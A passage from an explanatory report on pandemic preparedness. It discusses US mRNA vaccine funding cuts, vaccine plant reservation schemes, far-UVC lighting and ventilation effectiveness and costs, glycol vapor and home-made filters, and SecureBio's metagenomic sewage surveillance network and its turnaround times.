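The United States has been withdrawing from mRNA, the fastest vaccine platform. In May 2025 its health department cancelled more than $700 million in awards to Moderna for a bird flu vaccine. In August it wound down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that these vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections once the virus mutates, and favored older methods that use whole viruses. The mRNA vaccines' protection against COVID-19 infection did fade quickly, but their protection against severe illness lasted much longer. Manufacturers can also update mRNA vaccines quickly when a virus mutates. CEPI reports that Moderna took nine weeks to go from a change of strain to an approved vaccine for the Omicron variant. Whole-virus vaccines generally take longer, because the manufacturer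 has to grow the virus in eggs or cells.

The cancelled projects were mostly research, so the cuts didn't close factories directly. But production lines need products to make, and demand had already fallen sharply. Moderna's revenue fell from about $19 billion in 2022 to about $3 billion in 2024, and in January 2026 its chief executive said the company didn't plan to invest in new late-stage trials of vaccines for infectious diseases. CEPI has filled part of the gap with $54 million for the bird flu vaccine and money for a Bundibugyo program that includes Moderna's mRNA vaccine. The US State Department is among that program's funders. Congress also refused a proposed cut of about a third to BARDA, the agency that had run many of the cancelled projects.

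Moderna opened a factory at Harwell, near Oxford, in 2025 under a ten-year agreement with the British government. It can make up to 100 million doses a year, or 250 million in a pandemic. Two doses for each of Britain's 69 million people would take more than six months at the pandemic rate, even if every ingredient arrived on time.

In October 2026 the British government also announced an AI Biosecurity Lab. The government will contribute £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic will give up to £200 million between them in computing, model credits, access and technical support (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). The lab will focus on detecting threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster, and it will work with the medicines regulator. Under the plan, the lab will not manufacture anything. That is reasonable for a research organization, but its designs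 will be useful in an emergency only if others keep factories and trial sites ready. The month before, Britain had promised CEPI up to £100 million for its 2027–2031 program (CEPI, 2026), so the government is committing similar amounts to AI research and to readiness.

### Who pays for idle vaccine plants

Companies lose money every year they keep a factory empty for a pandemic that may not come, but governments can pay them to reserve capacity. In 2023, the European Commission agreed to spend up to €160 million a year to reserve the capacity to make 325 million doses annually, or about 50 cents per dose. If a pandemic comes once in 50 years, the fees add up to €8 billion per pandemic. COVID-19 cost the world about $230 billion a month if its losses are spread over five years, so the reservation would be worth the money even if it brought vaccines only slightly sooner. However, at two doses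 per person, the reserved capacity would cover only about 36% of the EU's population in the first year.

Retainers also leave a plant without practice, which Emergent's record shows is dangerous. Keeping a plant busy with ordinary vaccines is safer. The Serum Institute makes routine childhood vaccines in huge quantities, which pays its staff and keeps its equipment in use, and it can switch a line to a new product in an emergency. Switching delays other vaccines, so a government that relies on this approach may also have to pay for a stockpile of routine vaccines.

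Buyers can reduce a manufacturer's risk once an outbreak begins. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, agreed in November 2026 to buy up to 1.5 million doses of Oxford's Bundibugyo vaccine if the trial succeeds and regulators approve it, according to *Gavi Deals Secures Access To Ebola Bundibugyo Candidate Vaccine* (Cullinan, 2026). The Serum Institute had already made the active ingredient for more than half a million doses. If the vaccine fails, Gavi buys nothing and the ingredient is wasted, so CEPI's funding for early production ("push" funding) matters as well as Gavi's purchase commitment ("pull" funding). Both kinds of support come after the threat appears, and in August Lurie and Kelland warned that CEPI still lacked $128 million it needed to avoid delays to the late-stage trials.

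Defense budgets might be a steadier source of funding, since armies already pay for equipment they hope never to use. The Brown University Pandemic Center's *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (August 2026) introduced a report, written with CEPI and the research institute RAND Europe, on how defense and health agencies could work together. But defense money could go to the last threat rather than the next one. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States spent heavily on anthrax vaccine, which only Emergent BioSolutions supplied. A congressional investigation found that the vaccine had taken up nearly half of the Strategic National Stockpile's budget for a decade.

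## Far-UVC lighting and building ventilation

While people wait for a vaccine, cleaner indoor air can protect everyone in a room, including people who have taken off their masks to eat or don't yet know that a disease is spreading. Building owners can bring in more outdoor air, filter the indoor air, or disinfect it with ultraviolet light. Each method needs equipment in every room or air duct, so the work grows with the number of buildings.

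### How far-UVC kills germs

Schools near Philadelphia used ultraviolet lamps against measles in the 1940s. These lamps emit light at a wavelength of 254 nanometers, which damages a microbe's genetic material so that it can't multiply. The same light burns skin and eyes and can cause cancer and cataracts (Welch, Buonanno and colleagues, 2018, *Far-UVC light*). Installers therefore shine it across the top of the room, so it cleans only the air that drifts up there (Scientific American, *These UV Devices Could Keep Indoor Air Free of Viruses*).

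Far-UVC is ultraviolet light of about 200 to 235 nanometers. Biological material absorbs it so strongly that it hardly gets past the dead outer layer of the skin or the surface cells of the eye. It can still pass through a virus, which is far smaller than a human cell. Far-UVC also seems to work differently from older UV lamps. The virus's proteins absorb most of the energy and then damage the genetic material next to them, according to research reviewed in *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus* (Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues, 2024).

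Most far-UVC lamps contain krypton chloride gas, which glows at 222 nanometers. They also emit a little light at longer, more harmful wavelengths, so manufacturers add a filter to block it. The safety evidence is good but short-term. Mice that spent 66 weeks under the light developed no skin cancer from it, and workers observed for a year had negligible eye damage, but nobody has followed people through decades of exposure.

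The exposure limits reflect that uncertainty. An American body of industrial hygienists recommends at most 160 millijoules per square centimeter on the eyes and 480 on the skin over eight hours. The international guideline is 23 for both.

### Equivalent air changes

One air change per hour means that a room receives its own volume of clean air every hour. Because the clean air mixes with the old, this removes about 63% of the floating germs in an hour rather than all of them. Engineers compare other methods by their equivalent air changes per hour (eACH), the amount of clean air that would remove live germs equally fast. For ultraviolet light the formula is:

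eACH = 3.6 × k × E

Here k is the germ's susceptibility in square centimeters per millijoule, and E is the average irradiance, or light intensity, in microwatts per square centimeter. The 3.6 is there because a microwatt delivers a thousandth of a millijoule per second, or 3.6 millijoules per hour.

Buonanno and colleagues determined the necessary values for a room at Columbia University where staff clean mouse cages. The room has a floor area of 38 square meters and a 2.5-meter ceiling, for a volume of 95 cubic meters. They used a computer model to estimate the average irradiance from its four ceiling fixtures at 0.82. In a laboratory test, k was 12.4 for a common human coronavirus, so the lamps should provide 3.6 × 12.4 × 0.82, or about 37 eACH. The same calculation gives 59 eACH for influenza, with a k of 20.06, and 7 for mouse norovirus, with a k of 2.36.

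These values are uncertain. In *Far-UVC light (222 nm) efficiently and safely inactivates airborne human coronaviruses* (Buonanno, Welch and colleagues, 2020), the same laboratory needed 1.2 millijoules per square centimeter to inactivate 99.9% of that coronavirus, which implies a k of about 5.8 and 17 eACH. The later calculation gives higher values partly because it leaves out a small share of virus that is harder to kill.

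To estimate infections, suppose ten people work in a room of this size for eight hours and one of them breathes out 100 infectious doses an hour, where a dose is the amount that infects 63% of the people who inhale it. Each person breathes half a cubic meter of air an hour, the air is well mixed, and the building supplies three air changes of outdoor air an hour. A large portable filter delivers about 500 cubic meters of clean air an hour, according to *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues, 2022).

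| Air cleaning | Total air changes per hour, with equivalents | Coworkers infected, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor air only | 3 | 6.8 |
| Twice as much outdoor air | 6 | 4.5 |
| Outdoor air and one large portable filter | 8.3 | 3.6 |
| Outdoor air and far-UVC, mouse norovirus susceptibility | 10 | 3.1 |
| Outdoor air and far-UVC, coronavirus susceptibility | 40 | 0.9 |
| Outdoor air and far-UVC, influenza susceptibility | 62 | 0.6 |

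Seven large portable filters could match the lamps against the coronavirus, but few offices would tolerate the noise. Matching the lamps with outdoor air on a day 20°C colder than the room would take about 23 kilowatts of heating, unless the building recovered heat from its exhaust air. Open Access Government's *Revolutionising indoor air quality to stop pandemics with Germicidal Ultraviolet GUV technology* (2025), an interview, gives a rule of thumb of one eACH for each infectious dose shed per hour. At 100 air changes per hour, the infected worker in the example would infect an average of 0.4 coworkers a day.

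### Tests in real rooms

Eadie and colleagues ran the best-controlled test, in a sealed 32-cubic-meter chamber at the University of Leeds. They continuously sprayed in *Staphylococcus aureus*, supplied three air changes an hour, and counted live bacteria before and after switching on five ceiling lamps. At an intensity close to the international limit, the bacteria fell by 92%, equivalent to 35 air changes an hour. At an intensity based on the American skin limit, they fell by 98.4%, equivalent to 184 air changes an hour. A person standing directly under a lamp at that higher setting for eight hours would have received 415 millijoules per square centimeter, well over the American limit for eyes, though the average at head height was 78.

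The Columbia test took place during normal work. When staff empty the cages, the mouse bedding releases a norovirus that is harmless to people. Over four months, the researchers switched the lamps on and off in alternate weeks and took 20 air samples. Infectious virus in the air was 99.8% lower with the lamps on.

That result far exceeds the formula's prediction. The room already had about 36 air changes an hour, so another 7 should have cut the virus by only 16%. Taken at face value, the measurement implies 14,800 eACH. Buonanno and colleagues think the air was poorly mixed, which would reduce the figure to perhaps 1,480, but that is still about 200 times the prediction. The effect in the Leeds chamber also exceeded the formula's prediction, by a factor of about 15. Particles moving irregularly through a room may receive more light than those in a smooth laboratory airflow, and nobody knows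 exactly how much light the collected norovirus received. Until somebody explains the gap, planners should probably use the formula's lower numbers, though even those could be too high for a room where furniture casts shadows.

### Ozone

Far-UVC splits some of the oxygen in the air, forming ozone, a lung irritant. Ozone can then react with vapors from cleaning products, furniture and people to make fine particles. The Columbia team found no increase in either, but it hadn't expected one because its room was so heavily ventilated. *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter* (Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studied a harder case, a small conference room with 1.3 air changes an hour.

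Suppose a lamp adds 10 parts per billion of ozone an hour, and walls and furniture destroy ozone as fast as three air changes an hour would remove it. The ozone level settles at about 2.3 parts per billion with the conference room's ventilation and 0.3 with Columbia's. Far-UVC therefore works better as an addition to ventilation than as a replacement for it, and the worst-ventilated rooms, which need disinfection most, also build up the most ozone.

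### Whether fewer people fall ill

Older ultraviolet lamps have prevented infections in some settings. In a tuberculosis study that Eadie and colleagues cite, 35% of guinea pigs that breathed air from a hospital ward caught the disease, compared with 9.5% when lamps treated the air in the upper part of the room.

Recent results in care homes are less impressive. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of appliances that clean air as it passes through an ultraviolet zone. Four Australian homes switched them on and off in shared areas over 110 weeks. Infections were 9% lower with the appliances on, a difference that could easily be chance. An analysis of the long-term trend found 12% fewer infections a week, but the researchers added it after the pandemic had changed their plans.

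The appliances could not prevent infections that residents caught in their bedrooms. If 20% of infections happened in the treated areas and the appliances prevented 45% of those, the total would fall by 9%, the reduction the trial found. A lamp that worked perfectly in the same areas would prevent only 20% of all infections.

The first far-UVC trial in care homes reported a much bigger effect, but it is hard to believe. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, compared ten ordinary Danish homes with one that had lamps in its common rooms and another that also had them in bedrooms. Over six months, infections that needed hospital treatment were 88% lower in the home with fewer lamps. They were 31% lower in the home with more lamps, which could be chance, although more light should have helped at least as much.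 The researchers did not assign the homes at random, and the more successful one had younger residents and cleaned its common rooms every day. The count also included urinary infections, which rarely spread through the air, and one of the researchers worked for the lamp manufacturer. The team calls the results preliminary.

Better trials are under way. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, by Nix, Meeker and colleagues (2024), describes a randomized trial of far-UVC in Nova Scotia care homes. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a French trial that placed 848 ultraviolet devices in 12 nursing homes. Some of the devices have hidden filters that block the light, so nobody can tell which ones are working. The trial's second winter ended in April 2026. AI labor can analyze such a trial in an afternoon, but the data still take whole winters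 to collect.

Farm trials may show sooner whether far-UVC works. Texas A&M AgriLife, a university agricultural service, is testing whether it can kill bird flu on poultry farms without harming the birds (Dhingra, 2026, *Texas A&M AgriLife tests far-ultraviolet light to prevent bird flu in poultry*). Chickens stay in the same building day and night, so they don't catch the disease in places without lamps. But poultry houses are dusty, and the virus also spreads through droppings and on equipment, so the lamps could fail there and still work in an office.

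There is strong evidence that far-UVC kills airborne germs, but no randomized trial has yet shown that it prevents infections in people. A benefit in crowded rooms seems likely, but its size is unknown.

### Price, output and demand

Far-UVC fixtures cost about $1,000, or about $500 for the cheapest, and roughly 20 small companies sell them, according to *Thoughts on far-UVC after working in the field for 8 months*. Damon Binder, whose research went into the four-pillar plan, has argued that filters do the same job for less. Kaufman (2026) disagrees in *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration*. Kaufman calculates that in a 30-square-meter room, the $500 Aerolamp lamp costs $53 per equivalent air change per hour (eACH) over its life, the same as the cheapest filter at full speed. At full speed the filter is so loud that people unplug it, and at half speed it costs twice as much per eACH.

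Lamps do better in bigger rooms, because the light travels further before it hits a wall. In a room eight times larger, the same lamp costs about $270 per eACH, allowing for its loss of output with age, compared with about $420 for the filter at full speed and $850 at half speed. Binder accepted this point and added the cheaper lamp to his comparison. But one lamp provides only about two eACH in the larger room, so reaching 20 would take about nine lamps. A lamp's eACH also depends on the germ. Kaufman's model gives a median of 11.6 for a new lamp in the small room, but the figure ranges from 0.4 to 44 across 25 bacteria and viruses. A filter catches all of them about equally well, along with smoke and pollen.

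Exposure limits reduce the output further. At the brightest point measured in the Columbia room, eight hours of exposure would deliver about 80 millijoules per square centimeter, half the American limit for eyes but 3.5 times the international one. Dimming the lamps to meet the international limit there would reduce the coronavirus figure from 37 eACH to about 11. The Danish team avoided much of this loss by modeling where people sit, tilting the lamps and switching them off for a third of the time. AI labor could do this planning for every room in a country.

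Lamps also wear out. Ushio, which makes the bulbs in the Aerolamp and in a $2,500 competitor, expects them to lose 30% of their output over 11,000 hours, or 15 months of continuous use. Today's technology might eventually become two-thirds cheaper. Solid-state emitters, similar to LEDs, could become far cheaper than that, but mass production is probably five to ten years and tens to hundreds of millions of dollars away. A 2023 request for information from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) listed poor material quality and low electrical conductivity among the obstacles. AI systems could help find better materials, but someone would still have to grow the crystals and build the production line.

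Better evidence would bring more orders for far-UVC lamps, but no company wants to pay for trials because a successful one would also help its competitors, as Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* explains. Without trials, health agencies don't recommend the lamps, few people buy them and nobody builds a large factory. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) doesn't test ultraviolet devices before they go on sale, so American rules are not the main obstacle. However, building managers often want a certified product, and the Aerolamp's makers are still working on a certified version.

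A government could get around this by ordering lamps for several hundred care homes and randomly choosing which get them first. The installation would also serve as the trial, and the order would give manufacturers a reason to expand.

### Lamps for American nursing homes

One of the Danish homes used 30 lamps in common rooms for 76 residents, and the other used 96 for 89 residents, including one in most bedrooms. At those ratios, American nursing homes, which have about 1.2 million residents, would need about 470,000 lamps for common rooms alone, or 1.3 million if most bedrooms also had one. At $500 to $1,000 each, the 470,000 lamps would cost $240 million to $470 million.

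Reliable figures for yearly production are hard to find. If each of the 20 vendors sold 1,000 fixtures a year, supplying the 470,000 needed for the common rooms would take about 24 years, even without replacing worn-out lamps. On the Danish schedule a lamp reaches 11,000 hours in about three and a half years, so sales at that rate could never keep more than about 70,000 lamps in good condition. Production would have to rise about sevenfold just to replace worn-out lamps in a fully equipped sector. At ten times the assumed rate, factories could supply all 470,000 in a little over two years.

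The supply of electricians is a smaller problem. At two hours per lamp, 470 electricians could install the common-room lamps in a year, and lamps on stands only need to be plugged in. Landlords may cause more delay in offices, because they would pay for the ceiling work while the employers renting the space would save on sick days.

Portable filters could reach nursing homes sooner. The common rooms in the first Danish home hold roughly 1,200 cubic meters of air, so adding ten air changes an hour would take about 23 large machines. Equipping all American nursing homes this way would take around 370,000, and manufacturers already sell millions of air purifiers a year. The filters would provide less protection than the lamps should in theory, but a government could buy them this winter.

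### Ventilation standards and the pace of retrofits

In 2023 ASHRAE, the professional society for heating and ventilation engineers, published Standard 241, on controlling infectious aerosols. It sets the amount of clean air each person should get when infection risk is high, such as 15 liters per second in an office and 20 in a classroom. Building owners can meet it with any combination of outdoor, filtered and disinfected air. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

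To meet the standard, the ten people in the example office would need 540 cubic meters of clean air an hour, or 5.7 air changes. They already have three, and one large portable filter would more than cover the rest. But at exactly 5.7 air changes, the infected worker would still infect about 4.7 of nine coworkers. Meeting the standard would help a lot against ordinary colds and flu, but it wouldn't contain somebody who sheds 100 doses an hour.

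Increasing airflow through ducts takes longer. Abboushi and colleagues (2022) note that many existing systems are too small for high air-change rates and that running them harder uses more energy. They cite an estimate that ultraviolet lamps in the upper part of a room can add the equivalent of 10 to 20 air changes for little energy. If ventilation systems last about 20 years and owners upgrade them only at replacement, even a compulsory standard would take about ten years to reach half of all buildings. In 2020, GAO estimated that about 36,000 American schools already needed to update or replace their heating, ventilation and cooling systems.

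Founders Pledge's *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped* includes an estimate of $120 billion to $420 billion for upgrading the air in all American buildings. Even that might not stop a very contagious disease. According to *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks*, mass use of ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light would cut transmission of a measles-like germ by 68%. If each case would otherwise infect 15 people, it would still infect almost five, so masks or vaccines would have to prevent the remaining infections.

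### The federal indoor-air program

In October 2025, the US agency ARPA-H awarded four teams up to $156 million over five years to research buildings that respond to germs automatically. ARPA-H's *BREATHE research teams kick off efforts to enhance indoor air quality* describes systems in which sensors will identify germs or allergens in the air and software will then increase ventilation or start disinfection. The teams will test their systems in Mayo Clinic emergency departments, 60 schools, military hospitals and several daycare centers.

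The teams had prototypes after nine months. SEJ's *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease* (2026), which excerpts a New York Times report, describes one from the engineer Linsey Marr that measured a dust-mite allergen almost in real time, a job that used to take two days. The next stage will be much slower. ARPA-H wants the systems to reduce respiratory illness among building users by 25% and return 10% on the investment, and the teams will collect up to four years of data to test this. More AI labor could improve the sensors and software during those years, but the improvements would change the product being tested.

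Cleaning the air only when a sensor detects something saves energy and makes sense for flu, but it is riskier against an engineered pathogen because most of the sensors are designed to detect particular microbes and might miss a new one. The program's budget is about 0.1% of the lower estimate for upgrading every building, so the program can show what works but can't install it widely.

### Glycol vapor and home-made filters

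The four-pillar plan takes a different approach to indoor air that needs very little construction. It aims to produce a guidebook or AI assistant good enough that a randomly chosen group of people could retrofit a building within two weeks, using existing or stockpiled materials. The building should then let in between a thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of the germs outside. The team thinks this could be possible by the end of 2027 for $5 million to $10 million a year.

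The plan sets such a high bar because of mirror bacteria. Opening a window helps against a disease that spreads only between people, but it would let in bacteria that live in soil and dust. Relying on ultraviolet light alone would also be difficult. In a house where outdoor air leaks in at half an air change an hour, keeping indoor levels at a thousandth of outdoor levels would take about 500 eACH. By the formula, reaching that rate even for a germ as fragile as the coronavirus would take an eight-hour dose of light twice the American limit for eyes.

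Home-made filters are the quickest option against ordinary airborne spread. A Corsi-Rosenthal box is a household fan taped to a cube of furnace filters, and almost anyone can build one in an hour. A good one delivers around 1,000 cubic meters of clean air an hour, which would reduce the infections in the example office from 6.8 to about 2.4. In an emergency, though, filters could run short along with N95s, because many use similar charged plastic fibers.

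These boxes wouldn't meet the plan's target for outdoor germs. A typical furnace filter of the recommended grade may catch only half of the particles that are hardest to trap, so air would have to pass through ten in a row to bring germs down to a thousandth of the outdoor level. A HEPA filter catches 99.97% in one pass, but if 1% of the incoming air leaks around it, the building can't get below a hundredth. The plan therefore proposes testing whether people can turn household insulation into HEPA-grade filters and use a furnace fan to keep the indoor pressure higher, so that air leaks out rather than in.

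Triethylene glycol, a chemical that gas companies use to dry natural gas, might protect many buildings at once. Its thin vapor condenses on airborne droplets and kills the germs in them. American researchers showed in the 1940s that glycol vapors killed airborne bacteria and flu virus. In 2021, the EPA gave Georgia and Tennessee emergency permission to use a triethylene glycol product against COVID-19. The four-pillar team calculates that the United States makes enough each year to continuously treat the air in all its industrial buildings and some homes.

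The evidence for glycol vapor is weaker than for filters. Most of it comes from laboratories or from small trials that are now about 80 years old, and how well the vapor works depends on humidity. Theatrical fogs that contain glycols have irritated performers' throats, though at much higher concentrations. Nobody has tested the vapor on mirror bacteria, which don't exist. New experiments on safety and effectiveness would take months rather than years. A government could run them now and plan how to move the chemical from gas plants to hospitals and food factories.

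AI systems could quickly write the plan's guidebook and adapt it to each house. To find out whether the guidebook works, testers would have to give it to ordinary people, wait up to two weeks while those people seal a building, and measure how many particles still get in. Ten rounds of testing, each with two weeks of sealing and a week of measurement, would take 30 weeks.

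## Metagenomic early-warning networks

Stockpiled masks and germ-killing lamps protect people from a new disease only if somebody notices it in time. Doctors usually discover an outbreak when sick people come to hospital, but some germs spread long before their victims feel ill. HIV typically takes eight to ten years to cause severe symptoms, and it spread for decades before doctors discovered it in the 1980s. The worst case in the essay *The four pillars* is an airborne disease with a similar delay, which could infect most of the world before anyone knew how dangerous it was.

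Ordinary laboratory tests would probably miss such a disease. The standard method, polymerase chain reaction (PCR), copies one chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure, so it finds only germs the laboratory is looking for. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads millions or billions of short fragments of whatever genetic material is in a sample, and software works out which organisms they probably came from. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* compares PCR to searching a document for one word and metagenomic sequencing to reading the document. SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit in the Boston area that runs a metagenomic early-warning network.

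Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample has historically been slower and more expensive than PCR, though costs have fallen, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Genomic surveillance* (2026).

### From the sewer to the alarm

Most samples in SecureBio's network come from sewage. A treatment plant collects a small sample of incoming sewage, often over 24 hours, and a courier takes it to a laboratory. Technicians concentrate the viruses, extract their genetic material and prepare it for the sequencing machine. Software then compares the sequences with databases of known organisms and flags anything suspicious. Experts check the flags, and officials decide whether to warn the public.

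The times below are rough and assume that no sample has to wait its turn.

| Step | Time | Main cost | What AI labor could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting sewage | 1 day | Plant staff and equipment | Choice of sites |
| Transport | 1 day or more | Couriers | Route planning |
| Laboratory work and sequencing | Up to 2 days | Technicians, and about $900 per billion reads | Scheduling, instructions for lab robots |
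| Computer analysis | Hours | Computing | Nearly all of it |
| Expert confirmation | Hours to days | Specialists' time | Most routine cases |
| Public alarm | Days or longer | Officials' time | Drafting and analysis |

These steps add up to about five days before officials get involved. SecureBio has usually taken 14 days. Its fastest time as of March 2026 was seven days, when a partner told a local health department on March 16 about measles in a sample from March 9 (SecureBio, 2026). Much of the extra time is probably spent waiting to run many samples together, which saves laboratories money. Most sites also send only one sample a week, so a virus that becomes detectable the day after a collection won't be sampled for another six days.

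AI labor has already helped with the later steps. SecureBio's software flags a small fraction of reads, but as the volume grew, the flags threatened to overwhelm the experts who review them. Frontier AI models now review the flags first, using a genetic database and written criteria, and settle the clear cases. This has cut the experts' workload by about 80%. Engineers also sped up a program that looks for signs of genetic engineering, from hours to a few minutes. But if analysis and confirmation took two of the 14 days, making both instant would still leave 12 days.

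Nasal swabs need less sequencing than sewage, which dilutes the virus, but collecting them takes more people. The Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025), as SecureBio's detection team was then called, had four workers collecting 300 to 800 swabs a week in Boston. If each worker costs $1,500 a week, a swab costs between $7.50 and $20 before sequencing. AI labor can analyze the swabs, but it can't persuade passersby to give them. If 0.1% of passersby were infected, 800 swabs would have only a 55% chance of including one from an infected person.

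Aircraft wastewater is another source, and a single collection can cover travelers from many places. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) describes a study with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the company Ginkgo. Human viruses made up a much larger share of the reads from aircraft samples than from city sewage, which contains more microbes from other sources. The result is preliminary, and SecureBio is trying to get samples from more aircraft.

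Each site also needs an agreement with whoever owns the sewage, and some partners restrict what SecureBio can publish. AI labor can draft an agreement in minutes, but the managers still have to sign it.

### How many reads it takes

Most of the genetic material in sewage comes from bacteria, and only a tiny share of the sequencing reads comes from any one human virus. This share largely determines how much sequencing a network needs. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated this share in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* by combining sewage data from earlier studies with local infection rates.

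Let R be the share of reads that come from the virus in a week when 1% of the population catches it. If the laboratory sequences n reads a week, it finds n × R reads of the virus for every 1% of people newly infected. By the time c percent of people have caught the virus, it has found n × R × c in total. To collect K reads of the virus by then, it needs:

n = K / (R × c)

Grimm and colleagues mostly set K at 100. For SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, R was about 6 in 100 million in samples from southern California. Detecting it when 0.1% of people are infected therefore takes 100 / (0.00000006 × 0.1), or about 17 billion reads a week. The study's prices imply a sequencing cost of about $900 per billion reads.

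| Origin of the samples | SARS-CoV-2 reads per billion at 1% weekly infections | Weekly reads needed for detection at 0.1% infected | Sequencing cost per site per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern California | 240 | 4.3 billion | $0.2 million |
| Southern California | 60 | 17 billion | $0.8 million |
| Ohio | 0.4 | 2,600 billion | $120 million |

Costs for the same virus differ 600-fold. Grimm and colleagues suspect that stormwater, time in the sewer and laboratory methods all contribute, but can't say how much each does. The data date from 2020 to 2022, and better methods may avoid results like Ohio's. The cost also depends on the virus. Norovirus infects the gut, so far more of it reaches the sewer, and the southern Californian samples would have needed only about 9 million reads a week to detect it at 0.1%.

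A laboratory can reduce the cost by using molecular probes to pull chosen viruses out of the sample before sequencing. For detection with 0.01% of people infected in southern California, this cut the estimated yearly cost from $7.87 million to $287,000. But the probes target only viruses chosen in advance, and they may make unexpected ones harder to find. *Testing wastewater for public health*, a handbook from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends running both targeted and untargeted sequencing, with the untargeted kind used to find unexpected viruses.

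### What a day of delay costs

The four-pillar plan aims to recognize any new pathogen at least a month before it would have infected most of the world. If infections double every three days, they grow from 0.1% of the population to 51% in nine doublings, or 27 days. Growth slows as fewer people remain to infect, which extends this to about 30 days. The plan therefore aims to detect a pathogen by the time 0.1% of people have caught it, which would be 340,000 people in the United States.

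At that rate, each day of delay increases the number of people infected by 26%. The table assumes that the laboratory finds the pathogen in a sample taken when 0.1% of Americans have caught it.

| Days from sample to alarm | Share infected at the alarm | Americans infected | Days left until half are infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 340,000 | 27 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 680,000 | 24 |
| 7 | 0.5% | 1.7 million | 20 |
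| 14 | 2.5% | 8.6 million | 13 |

Faster results can also reduce the amount of sequencing needed. To raise the alarm when 0.1% of people have caught a virus, a network with a 14-day delay must detect it in a sample taken when only 0.004% had caught it, which takes 25 times as many reads as detecting it at 0.1%. With a three-day delay, the network needs only twice as many. Cutting the delay from 14 days to three is therefore almost as useful as sequencing 13 times more.

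Delays matter less when a disease spreads slowly. If infections double every week, a 14-day delay multiplies them by four, compared with 25 if they double every three days. Nine doublings would take 63 days instead of 27. Even 63 days would be too short to develop a vaccine, but 27 would be enough to hand out masks from a stockpile.

### SecureBio's network and the three-day plan

SecureBio's sewage network, CASPER, has partners that include laboratories at the Universities of Missouri and Wisconsin-Madison. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* lists sites in cities such as Boston, Chicago, New York and Sacramento, and gives a typical depth of a billion read pairs per sample. (Most machines read each fragment from both ends, so a read pair counts as one read in the formula above.) By November 2025 the network had 31 sites in 19 cities. SecureBio has publicly shared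 data from 1,206 samples from 27 sites in nine states. Those sites serve about 13 million people, or 4% of Americans.

By March 2026 the network had detected measles 21 times. The first detection came from a single case in an area of more than a million people. Lungfish (2026), a group of CASPER partners, reports finding measles in two states' sewage before doctors had reported any cases there. One case in a million is a thousand times rarer than the four-pillar target, but these results don't show that the network could find a new virus that early. A few reads can identify a familiar virus like measles, but piecing together an unfamiliar one may take many more. SecureBio also doesn't know how many measles cases it missed.

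Sequencing gives more detail than an ordinary PCR test. In November 2025, SecureBio found mumps in sewage downstream from an international airport. The sequence exactly matched a vaccine strain used outside the United States, so it probably came from a recently vaccinated traveler rather than an outbreak. The network has also found a harmless engineered virus from vaccine research at one of its sites. This was a useful test of the software, which looks for reads with signs of genetic engineering and then tries to rebuild the surrounding genome.

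Sequencing is worse at measuring how common a virus is. A review on PREreview, a website for comments on unpublished papers, describes a study that sequenced 78 weekly sewage samples at about 1.1 billion reads each. The study found bird flu and influenza C, which nobody had been looking for, but the number of SARS-CoV-2 reads explained less than half of the variation in a more precise PCR measurement. An early-warning network can tolerate this because it mainly needs to detect that a virus is present.

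In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave SecureBio $17.2 million. Over about a year, SecureBio plans to cut its time from sample to result from 14 days to three, raise its sequencing to 80 billion read pairs a week and collect swabs in three more cities. It expects most of the time savings to come from better transport, automated laboratory preparation and faster data processing, rather than new research. Overnight shipping and two days in the laboratory would use all three days, leaving little room for delays.

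Money is the main limit on sequencing more. SecureBio's laboratory can process more than 80 samples a week but has run well below that because the disposable parts are expensive. At $900 per billion read pairs, sequencing 80 billion a week would cost about $3.7 million a year, a little over a fifth of the grant. SecureBio can buy this part of its capacity almost immediately, while a mask maker has to wait for machines.

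By the formula above, 80 billion read pairs a week would find a virus like SARS-CoV-2 when about 0.02% of the people at the network's sites had caught it, if the sewage resembled the southern Californian samples. The share would reach 0.04% after a three-day delay, well within the four-pillar target, but 0.5% after the current 14-day delay, five times the target. If the sewage resembled Ohio's, more than 3% of people would have caught the virus before the laboratory had enough reads. The estimate also assumes that the virus spreads evenly among the sites, and doesn't apply to cities outside the network.

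The OpenAI Foundation may pay for much more of this kind of work. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor expects it to invest at least $1 billion across several programs within a year and lists biosecurity among its priorities. Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the foundation's program to make society more resilient to AI, reports in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it is finalizing more than $130 million in grants. Zaremba wants the program's biosecurity money to support masks, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures as well as detection. The program also covers cybersecurity, AI safety and young people, so biosecurity will get only part of the money.

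The grant creates a possible conflict of interest, because SecureBio also tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological risks. A separate team with its own leadership and budget does the testing, the grant can pay only for detection work, and it places no limits on what SecureBio publishes. These protections are sensible, but they can't remove SecureBio's incentive to stay on good terms with a large donor.

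### Government programs

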